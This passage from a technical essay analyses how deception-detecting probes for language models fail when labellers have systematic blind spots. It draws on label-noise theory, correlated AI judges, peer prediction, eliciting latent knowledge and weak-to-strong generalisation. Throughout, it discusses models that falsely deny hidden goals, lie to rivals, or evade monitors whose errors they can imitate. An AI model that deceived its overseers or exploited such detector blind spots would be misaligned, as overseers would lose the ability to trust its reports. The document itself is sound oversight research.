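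The factor of two arises because the learner in the lower-bound proof knows where the weak-signal cases are. Someone who knew that the denials were suspect could toss a coin on those 500 and nowhere else. A team usually doesn't know this. Suppose the 8,500 transcripts marked honest fall into 17 recognisable groups of 500, and at most one group is a blind spot. A detector that copies the labeller makes at most 500 errors. A detector that overrules the labeller on one group makes no errors if that group is the blind spot, but 1,000 errors (500 missed deceptions and 500 false accusations) if the blind spot is elsewhere. Copying the labeller therefore minimises worst-case errors, even though it guarantees failure on the blind spot.

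This doesn't make it the best policy in practice, because a worst-case comparison doesn't account for a method's assumption usually being true. NoiseCluster beat ordinary training on images that suited its assumptions, which is consistent with the theorem.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reached a similar conclusion under conditions more favourable to the learner. They assume the two error rates sum to at most some $\rho < 1$ for every $x$, which excludes a labeller who misses every deception of some kind. They also assume that each class has examples whose true class is certain, like the "perfect examples" that Patrini and colleagues use to estimate error rates, and that only a limited number of cases lie close to the boundary. The worst-case excess error is still at least $\rho/16$, however large the dataset.

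To illustrate their construction with $\rho = 0.5$, consider a kind of response that is ambiguous even given the activations. In one world, two thirds of these responses are deceptive and the labeller misses a quarter of the deceptive ones, so $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.75 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the responses are labelled "deceptive". In another, one third are deceptive and the labeller catches them all but also labels a quarter of the honest ones "deceptive", which gives $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.25 = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The right verdict is "deceptive" in the first world and "honest" in the second. The labels do not determine which verdict is right, even though no error rate exceeds 25% and the labeller therefore has no blind spot. Unambiguous examples elsewhere don't help, because the error rates measured on them need not apply to the ambiguous cases.

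Im and Grigas also describe ordinary training as optimal, but only in the sense that its excess error grows in proportion to $\rho$. Their upper bound on the share of mistakes, 48 times the lower bound, is $3\rho$ plus a term that shrinks with more data. At $\rho = 0.5$ it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. Zhu and colleagues' result is much tighter. Both papers leave room for better methods if the team has correct labels or can defend stronger assumptions.

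One such assumption is Menon and colleagues' condition that the two error rates are equal at each $x$ and below one half. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with two classes, no other pattern of errors leaves the best classifier unchanged for every possible truth. In dataset B, the labeller's error rate is 1 on false denials and 0 on true ones.

### High accuracy with 40% of labels wrong

Zhu and colleagues tested the policy of ignoring label errors on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR image collections with labels from human annotators. They trained a logistic regression on fixed features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. They used the noisy labels without correction and chose the regression's settings by cross-validation on the same labels. A standard deception probe has the same design, but uses activations instead of image features.

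The method beat the leading published results on five of six sets of labels. On the 100-class set it reached 83.17% accuracy, against 73.79% for the best earlier method. On the noisiest ten-class set, where 40.21% of the labels were wrong, it came second, with 95.71% against 96.34%. Much of the advantage presumably comes from DINOv2's features, since Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on feature quality.

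A classifier can be right about 96% of the time even when 40% of its training labels are wrong. The bound depends on the share of cases with no signal, and with ten classes that share can be far smaller than the share of wrong labels, because the correct label can still be the most common one. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that at most 4% of the pictures in the noisiest set have no signal. If so, the bound for ten classes is at most 3.6%, which is compatible with about 96% accuracy. Dataset B has only 5% wrong labels, but all of them are on cases with no signal.

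The 4% figure came from training one classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, then comparing their predictions. A team with only the noisy labels could not have made that estimate or known whether its dataset was more like CIFAR-N or dataset B.

### Adding more labellers

If one labeller is not enough, a team can collect verdicts from several labellers for each transcript. The classic way to combine them comes from medicine, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers.

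For deception labels, the procedure usually starts from the majority vote as a provisional truth. It estimates each labeller's miss rate and false-alarm rate against that provisional truth, then uses the rates to recalculate how likely each transcript is to be deceptive. It repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. If $\pi$ is the share of transcripts that are deceptive and $\tilde{y}_m$ is the verdict of labeller $m$, the recalculation is

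$$P(Y=1 \mid \tilde{y}_1, \dots, \tilde{y}_M) \;\propto\; \pi \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\tilde{y}_m \mid Y=1)$$

with the matching product for $Y=0$. Suppose 20% of transcripts are deceptive, and each of three labellers misses 30% of deceptions and accuses 10% of honest responses. Two verdicts of "deceptive" and one of "honest" then give an 80% chance of deception. If all three labellers say "honest", the chance is 0.9%.

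Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the labellers' errors are independent once the true label is known. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the model also assumes a labeller's response depends on the item only through its true label. A blind spot violates this assumption because the miss rate depends on the kind of deception. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a simplification of reality that has proved very useful. It also notes that later work established when the model's parameters are identifiable, but those results assume that the model holds.

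In a variation on dataset B, three labellers all miss the 500 false denials, and each independently misses 10% of the other 1,500 deceptions. None of them labels an honest response deceptive. Each labeller's true miss rate is $(500 + 150)/2{,}000 = 32.5\%$, but the verdicts fit the Dawid–Skene model perfectly with 1,500 deceptive transcripts, 8,500 honest ones and a miss rate of 10%. The procedure will correctly recover nearly all of the other 1,500 deceptions, including those that individual labellers missed, but it will classify the false denials as honest. The fit would show no sign of this error, and adding a hundred labellers with the same blind spot would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

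Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state the underlying problem in one line of algebra. Write labeller $j$'s verdict as the truth plus an error, $g_j(x) = f(x) + e_j(x)$. For any function $h$,

$$g_j = f + e_j = (f + h) + (e_j - h)$$

Adding $h$ to the truth $f$ and subtracting it from every labeller's error leaves every verdict unchanged. In the true-denial world, $f$ and all the errors are 0 on the denials. If $h$ is 1 on the denials and 0 elsewhere, this change produces the false-denial world, where on the denials $f$ is 1, every labeller's error is −1, and every verdict is still 0.

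The difference between two labellers' verdicts is the difference between their errors, $g_j - g_k = e_j - e_k$, so any error they share cancels out. Comparing verdicts can therefore reveal errors peculiar to one labeller, but not an error that all the labellers share.

Li and Cai then study how to weight several imperfect labellers when training a model on their verdicts. They construct two worlds with the same verdicts, but the best weights for two labellers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other, so even unlimited unlabelled data cannot determine which weights to use. Their experiments are synthetic and their broader theory covers only squared loss and linear learners, but the algebra above needs neither restriction. They also consider Dawid–Skene-type assumptions and point out that unlabelled data cannot verify them.

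### AI judges share mistakes

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much labellers' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine language models from seven families. On the main dataset, the models decided whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

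If $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

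The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% here, slightly worse than a simple majority. Across four datasets, the best stable way of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the average correlation was 0.389 between families and only 0.047 higher within them. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, their errors became more correlated.

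Some of these "errors" are probably defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. People share errors too, though less. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

The overlap may grow as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions, measuring how similar their mistakes were after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend does not establish the cause, and an initial check suggested that harder questions explained little of it.

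Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One 72-billion-parameter judge marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a larger rival. On the multiple-choice version, the small model scored 41% and the rival 51%. A judge that accepts a false answer because it would have given the same one is much like the Chinese-model judges that Hollinsworth and colleagues expected to accept politically convenient falsehoods.

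None of these tasks involved deception, so the numbers do not apply directly to it. Still, they are a good reason not to assume by default that the AI labellers on a panel are independent.

### Peer prediction as a possible counterexample

Peer prediction seems to do what the argument forbids. It rewards truthful answers without anyone knowing the truth. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply it to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely participant $t$'s answer $A_t$ is, first without and then with participant $s$'s answer $A_s$ in view. The score for $s$ is the improvement:

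$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

The idea is that an informed, honest answer helps to predict what others will say, including where they are likely to go wrong.

In the experiments, a model with eight billion parameters lost accuracy after training on 50,000 deceptive answers, then regained most of it after further training to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This worked even though the expert was a model with only 0.135 billion parameters. Using a seven-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. The scores also separated honest from deceptive participants when there were three of each from different model families, so the method does more than reward agreement with a majority.

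It avoids the two-world argument by using other participants' answers to the same question and by adding assumptions. The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another. A second theorem instead assumes large pools drawn from the same population. Under these conditions honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no participant gains by deceiving alone if the others are honest. The theorems do not cover participants who deceive together.

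Qiu and colleagues tested that case with four participants. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. With a much weaker expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive participants, and the results were mixed with three. Deceptive answers therefore do not always score higher when most participants are deceptive. The outcome depends on the expert and on who else is answering.

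Peer prediction encourages labellers to report what they believe, but a labeller with a blind spot already does that. If every labeller sincerely believes the false denials are honest, their verdicts predict one another well, and the method does not favour the correct verdict, which none of them would give.

### Is the answer already in the activations?

Someone who works with probes might object that the two worlds can't both be real. Deception depends on the model's internal state, so the complete activations may determine whether a denial is a lie. If they do, the same activations can't occur with a lie in one world and an honest statement in the other.

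This may well be true, but the team still has to know what the activations mean. Suppose the 500 denials share an activation pattern that no other transcript has. The pattern might represent the model concealing a goal, or merely being asked about its goals. Both interpretations fit all the data. Clustering can find the group and a probe can recognise it, but neither can determine which interpretation is correct, and the only labels in the data come from the labeller. Zhu and colleagues' theorem applies to any features, including activations, as long as the learner makes no further assumptions.

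The team could supply the name with a linking assumption, such as that any response whose activations resemble those of visible deceptions is also deceptive. If the false denials do resemble them, this assumption rules out the true-denial world, and a detector can correct its labeller. But the assumption could be wrong. The visible deceptions in dataset B all contradict something a reader can check, so their shared activation pattern might reflect a conflict with the evidence in the transcript. A false denial of a hidden goal need not involve such a conflict.

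A team can benefit from such an assumption without being certain of it. If experiments on other models make the team 90% confident that the denials are false, flagging them all gives an expected 50 errors, compared with 450 for following the labeller. But labels from this labeller cannot change that confidence, however many the team collects. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other, and these labels are equally probable in both worlds.

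## Whether the detector learns the labeller's concept or the model's deception

The detector could learn the labeller's concept, meaning the rule that predicts what the labeller would say, or it could learn whether the model deceived. When the labels fit both, which one it learns depends on what the activations contain and on which rules the training procedure tends to produce.

### A probe with two features

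Suppose the activations contain only two features. Feature $v$ is 1 if the response conflicts with something a reader can check, which is the cue the labeller uses. Feature $d$ is 1 if the model has an internal sign of deception, which the labeller never sees. In dataset B, a visible deception is $(v, d) = (1, 1)$, a hidden one is $(0, 1)$ and an honest response is $(0, 0)$.

The probe's score is $c + w_v v + w_d d$, and training minimises the squared difference between the score and the label. Since the labeller marks hidden deceptions honest, a perfect fit needs

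$$c = 0, \qquad c + w_d = 0, \qquad c + w_v + w_d = 1$$

for honest responses, hidden deceptions and visible deceptions respectively. The only solution is $w_v = 1$ and $w_d = 0$. The probe ignores a perfect sign of deception because the labels of the hidden cases count against it.

Removing the 500 hidden deceptions from the training data eliminates the middle equation, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Training procedures usually find solutions with small weights, and the smallest solution, measured by $w_v^2 + w_d^2$, is $w_v = w_d = \tfrac{1}{2}$. Hidden deceptions then score ½ and honest responses score 0.

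| Training labels | $w_v$ | $w_d$ | Visible | Hidden | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden deceptions marked honest (dataset B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden deceptions left out | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Random quarter of deceptions marked honest (dataset A) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. The AUROC for separating hidden deceptions from honest responses is 0.5 with the wrong labels and 1 without them. Dataset A's random errors leave all the weight on $d$. In general, if the labeller never labels honest responses deceptive, $w_d$ equals the share of hidden deceptions the labeller catches, and $w_v$ equals the share of visible deceptions the labeller catches minus $w_d$.

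When the hidden cases are left out, the result depends on how strongly the activations represent each feature. If $d$ takes the values 0 and $s$ instead of 0 and 1, the smallest solution gives hidden deceptions a score of $s^2/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.2 when $s$ is ½ and 0.8 when $s$ is 2. Logistic regression behaves similarly. With little or no penalty on the weights, it approaches the direction that separates the two labels by the widest margin, which here is also the direction of the smallest solution.

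### Translating the model or simulating the human

The same choice arises in a thought experiment about far more capable systems. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor must account for this to forecast the video, even though the video will look normal. The developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault from the predictor's internal state, using people's answers as labels.

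A reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and so reports the theft. It could also learn to be a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and so reports that the diamond is safe. The two behave identically in training if people only answer questions they can get right, but if people make systematic mistakes, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. In the two-feature example, the simulator corresponds to $v$ and the translator to $d$.

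Christiano and colleagues argue that penalising complexity in training may not select the translator over the simulator. A simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator needs only to locate a few human concepts in the predictor, which seems to favour the translator. But the simulator's size depends only on the human's model of the world, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. People in such a world would know about objects, such as a shape that glides diagonally, but not about cells. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, while a simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, so the simulator is simpler if the objects are large enough.

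Limiting the reporter's computation might work better, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But this fails if human reasoning about the training examples is easy to reproduce. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports on a public contest that drew 197 further proposals. Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary when the video stays the same, since a simulator's answers would not. The organisers' counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider. Most of their counterexamples similarly assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating.

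These are worst-case arguments, in which one plausible failure is enough to reject a method, so they provide little evidence about how often training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues also regard labelling mistakes as the easier part of the problem. They suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident it is wrong, having an AI critic point out what the person may have missed, and rechecking the few labels with the most influence. If training already favours the translator, it should tolerate a few errors. By their estimate, a reporter that needs 10,000 examples could withstand an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. In dataset B the rate is 1 in 20, and the labeller is confident in every wrong label.

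The simplicity argument also changes when the reporter is a linear probe, which is far too small to contain a model of human reasoning or a dictionary of the predictor's concepts. A probe can only pick out features already in the activations, so the "simple" choice is whichever feature is strongest there. A language model trained on human writing is likely to represent how a reader would judge a text. Christiano and colleagues also consider that the reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people.

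### When correct labels fit two rules

The correct but ambiguous labels in *The Truth Was Never Gone* come from a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial so that a probe cannot succeed by tracking the letter.

On ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the prescribed answer, the one the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on these trials could be tracking either. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer therefore ranks the true bits backwards.

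The main model was Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. Over three training runs, final-layer probes trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 in all three runs.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of aliasing. The mixed probes had about 700 training examples to the ally probes' 350 or so, and they had correct labels for rival trials. The prompt also stated the bit, so a probe may have read a retained copy of the input. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on one model was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This counts against simple copying, but no model in that version reliably deceived rivals.

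Aliasing produced a backwards probe only some of the time. In the models where the ally probe failed at the final layer, it often scored 1.000 at earlier layers. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their final-layer ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. The two-feature arithmetic may explain the extreme scores. An aliased probe ranks all rival trials correctly if the activations represent the truth more strongly than the prescribed answer, and ranks them all backwards if the prescribed answer is stronger. The prescribed answer plausibly becomes stronger near the output, where the model is about to produce it.

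The ally probe's training data resemble the two-feature example without the hidden cases, in that the probe can fit the labels whether or not it learns the truth. A blind spot adds wrong labels, so training penalizes the probe for learning the truth. The remedy in this experiment was correct labels for the deceptive trials, which a labeller with a blind spot cannot supply.

Examples from outside the blind spot can also separate the two rules. Suppose some honest mistakes also conflict with the evidence, so they are $(1, 0)$, and the labeller correctly marks them honest. If the hidden deceptions are still left out, the only perfect fit is $w_v = 0$ and $w_d = 1$, and every hidden deception scores 1. The labeller must be able to tell an honest mistake from a lie and know which transcripts to leave unlabelled.

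### Probes on models trained to err

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report more encouraging evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models, eight for each of 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to follow a wrong rule when it mentioned "Bob". In one set, the questions were whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and Bob's rule was to look for words such as "not" and "never".

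They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts only and tested them on Bob's. The training labels again matched both the correct answer and the model's own output. This time the probes usually gave the correct answer even when the model did not. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones.

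Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the kind of prompt used for training. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts. Two methods that hardly use labels rarely followed the model's output at any layer, but they were less accurate overall.

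They also ran the experiment in reverse, which is closer to the case of a labeller with a blind spot. They trained probes on Bob's prompts with Bob's wrong labels, then tested them on Alice's prompts. The probes did not switch to the correct answers when the model did, which implies that they had mostly learned Bob's rule. The truth could still be decoded from Bob's activations, since a probe trained there on correct labels reached an AUROC of about 0.86, almost the same as in Alice's.

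So the models kept a representation of the truth that did not depend on what they were about to output, and the labels determined whether a probe used it. Most of these models had learned their errors through small changes to their weights, which may have left that representation unusually intact. But when the researchers retrained all the weights, an ordinary logistic probe's recovery on the hard questions fell only from 68% to 63%. A model that errs whenever a name appears is still very different from one that conceals a goal.

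### Students that outperform weak supervisors

The strongest reason to expect a detector to surpass its labeller comes from an OpenAI project. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured what share of the possible improvement the student achieved:

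$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct labels. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. An added loss that reinforced GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Linear probes on images showed the same effect. AlexNet, an old image classifier, supplied labels that were 56.6% accurate. A probe trained on those labels, using features from a network trained without labels, reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels.

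Students recovered much less of the gap, only about 10%, when predicting which of two answers people would prefer, the task closest to labelling a chatbot's responses. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as it learned the supervisor's errors.

In all the tasks, students copied some of their supervisors' errors. But larger students copied fewer than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models have trouble reproducing the mistakes of small ones, so the results may depend on how easy the errors are to imitate.

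They tested this with linear probes on a set of science questions. The supervisors were probes that used only some of the activation's numbers, and the students used all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The students barely improved on their supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' errors with the same number of random ones, the students became much more accurate than their labels. They also added random errors to the labels of one of these supervisors. The student was then about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

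A final test made the supervisor trivial to imitate by writing its answer into every prompt. Recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the added loss. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human judgments, which would make their main results too optimistic.

The warning already applies to deception detectors. The labeller judges the transcript's text, which the probed model has also processed. If the labeller writes "deceptive" because a statement conflicts with a log file, the model's activations very likely represent that conflict, which makes the labeller's errors easy for the probe to imitate. A small model's errors on a language task are a less demanding test of whether a detector can avoid learning its labeller's mistakes.

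### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai give this pattern an exact form for squared loss and linear learners. With the supervisor's label again written as the truth plus an error, $g = f + e$, split the error into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student can represent with its features and a part $e_\perp$ that it cannot. In the simplest case, where the student finds the best fit to the labels within what it can represent, the average squared errors are

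$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student reproduces all of $e_\parallel$ and filters out $e_\perp$, so its error is lower than its supervisor's if $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is larger than $A$.

In the two-feature example, $A$ is 0 because the probe could fit the truth perfectly. The labeller's average squared error is $500/10{,}000 = 0.05$ on both datasets. In dataset B, the error is −1 on hidden deceptions and 0 elsewhere, which is exactly $v - d$. A probe with both features can represent this error fully, so it inherits the full 0.05. In dataset A, the probe can represent only the average error on deceptions, −0.25, so it inherits $0.25^2 \times 0.2 = 0.0125$ and filters out the other three quarters. The inherited part doesn't harm the ranking, because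 it lowers the score of every deception equally.

If the probe could use only $d$, it would score every deception 0.75 on either dataset, like the cruder models described earlier. A blind spot therefore harms a probe through features that predict the labeller's mistakes, and adding such features can make the probe worse.

A less accurate labeller can produce a better probe. Suppose another labeller misses 40% of all deceptions at random, which gives 800 wrong labels, compared with 500 from the labeller with the blind spot. The probe inherits an error of $0.4^2 \times 0.2 = 0.032$ instead of 0.05, and it ranks every deception above every honest response. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

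Their formula does not strictly cover logistic regression or networks whose features change during training. But it matches Burns and colleagues' results with logistic probes, where random errors disappeared and imitable ones remained.

### Teachers with a known bias

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teacher models whose errors had a known pattern. Their image datasets each contained a misleading cue. In one, most birds of a given type appeared against the same kind of background, and only 5% of the pictures were exceptions. A teacher trained on such data tends to rely on the background, so it does worse on the exceptions. In both teacher and student, only the final classifier of a pretrained network was trained, so the student was much like a probe.

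In their theory, a student with enough examples always improves on its teacher if the minority makes up the same share of both models' training data. The improvement tends to shrink as the two shares move apart, and it can vanish. In the experiments, too, students of biased teachers gained most when their own data were as unbalanced as the teacher's, and gained less as their data became more balanced.

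This is surprising because balancing the data normally helps against misleading cues. The two-feature example suggests this may happen because a more balanced dataset contains more of the examples that the biased teacher mislabels. If the same holds for deception, a team could make its detector worse by collecting extra transcripts of a suspected hidden kind and sending them to the same labeller.

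Liu and colleagues also found a remedy. After the first round of training, they retrained the student on only the examples where it was most confident, using generalised cross-entropy, the loss that gives less influence to labels to which the model assigns low probability. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, networks and type of imbalance. The average relative improvement on the four datasets ranged from 4.3% to 11.7%. On the bird pictures, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose by 21.1%.

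For biased teachers with balanced student data, selecting examples improved accuracy more than changing the loss function did. Removing the selection lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while returning to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 0.5 to 1.0 points. The confident subset contained fewer minority examples, which the teacher was most likely to mislabel. This fits the earlier calculation, in which leaving out the hidden deceptions was better than training on their wrong labels.

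The method may not carry over to a true blind spot. A biased teacher can still label most minority examples correctly. In dataset B, the selection would keep the hidden deceptions, for the same reason that confident learning keeps them. Liu and colleagues also note that, in earlier work on correctly labelled data, generalised cross-entropy made models rely more on misleading cues. They attribute their success to using it only on the confident subset.

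### When a probe recovers deception despite its labels

A probe can do better than a labeller with a blind spot if the probe's features do not predict which deceptions the labeller will miss. This condition is unlikely to hold when the labeller relies on cues in the text, since the model has processed the same text. It is more plausible when the labeller's mistakes depend on something outside the transcript, such as specialist knowledge that neither the labeller nor the model has.

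Recovery is also possible when hidden deceptions are rare in the training data and share a strong internal feature with visible ones. The usual penalty on large weights makes the outcome less all-or-nothing than it is with the exact fit. This example uses the two-feature probe again, with $c$ held at 0 and a penalty of $50\,(w_v^2 + w_d^2)$ added to the total squared error. The number of visible deceptions stays at 1,500, while the number of hidden ones that the labeller marks honest varies. Unrelated features also add random variation to every score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to make the ranking realistic.

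| Hidden deceptions marked honest | Average score of a hidden deception | AUROC, hidden against honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | above 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

With 50 wrong labels, the probe still finds nearly all the hidden deceptions, although the labeller found none, but with 5,000 it is barely better than guessing. The number of wrong labels needed to degrade a real probe this much would differ, because it depends on the penalty and on how strongly the activations represent each feature, but more labels from the same labeller would still tend to make the probe worse at finding these deceptions.

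The remaining condition is that visible and hidden deception share a feature. The calculation assumes this by giving both kinds the same $d$. Mallen and colleagues' results make it plausible that a model represents the truth in a way that carries over from one context to another, at least in its middle layers. But none of these experiments trained a probe on verdicts from a labeller who could recognise one kind of deception but not another.

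Dataset B is an unfavourable case by these standards because its false denials are numerous and easy to recognise, so a probe trained on it will probably learn the labeller's concept. The prospects are better for kinds of deception so rare that the labeller has had little chance to mislabel them.

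## Why test scores can hide the failure

A team that trained a probe on dataset B would normally test it on transcripts held out from training. If the same labeller marked those transcripts too, the test repeats the labeller's mistakes. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns that when one mechanism labels all the data, high accuracy on a supposedly independent test set may only mean that the method has fitted the mechanism's systematic errors.

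### Scoring detectors on dataset B's labels

Suppose the test set has the same make-up as dataset B: 8,000 honest responses, 1,500 visible deceptions and 500 false denials that the labeller marks honest. A copying detector flags the same responses as the labeller and so misses the false denials, while an accurate detector flags all 2,000 deceptions and no honest responses.

| | Copying detector, observed labels | Copying detector, true labels | Accurate detector, observed labels | Accurate detector, true labels |
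|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall on hidden deception | no such cases | 0% | no such cases | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% | 5.9% | 0% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The copying detector gets a perfect score against the observed labels, while the accurate detector flags 500 lies that the labeller missed, which are all counted as false alarms.

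Random errors in the test labels do less harm. On dataset A, the accurate detector also scores 95% against the labels, while a detector that misses all the false denials scores 92.5%. On dataset B, the detector that misses the false denials scores higher than the accurate one.

Cross-validation on the labeller's verdicts would therefore always select the detector that copies the labeller. A larger test set would narrow the error bars, but the scores would still be wrong.

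Calibration measured against the labels is misleading in the same way. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often responses are deceptive, so 10% of the responses it scores at 0.1 should be deceptive. The copying detector gives 8,500 responses a score of 0, and none of them has the label "deceptive", so it looks perfectly calibrated, although 5.9% of them are deceptive. The accurate detector gives 2,000 responses a score of 1, and only 75% of those have the label "deceptive", so it looks overconfident.

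The choice of threshold can also prevent correct flags. Suppose a detector ranks the false denials below the visible deceptions but above every honest response, and the team allows it to flag at most 1% of the responses labelled honest, which is 85 responses. The 500 false denials are labelled honest, so the detector can catch at most 85 of them. A lower threshold would have caught all 500 without flagging any honest response. Cooney and colleagues set their thresholds on answers to ordinary instructions, which is safer because a model has little reason to lie in those answers.

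Research on noisy labels has a similar problem. Northcutt and colleagues point out that researchers can either add artificial errors to clean data, which gives them a clean test set but unrealistic errors, or use data with natural errors, which usually means measuring accuracy on a noisy test set.

### Agreement between AI judges and people

When an AI judge supplies the test labels, the usual safeguard is to compare some of its verdicts with a person's. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether models were still deceptive after training. To check the judge, they drew 50 questions from DolusChat, a dataset in which the prompt contains a sensitive fact and each question has one truthful and one deceptive answer. One person labelled a response to each question without seeing the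 dataset's labels. The judge agreed with that person 86% of the time.

Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

About half the responses were deceptive, so chance agreement is about 50% and $\kappa = (0.86 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.72$. With only 50 items, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is 76% to 94%. This includes the 91% that *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reported for the same kind of judge.

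This is decent evidence that the judge works on DolusChat, where it can compare the answer with the sensitive fact in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the judge can catch false denials of a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues state that they studied only deception detectable from the conversation.

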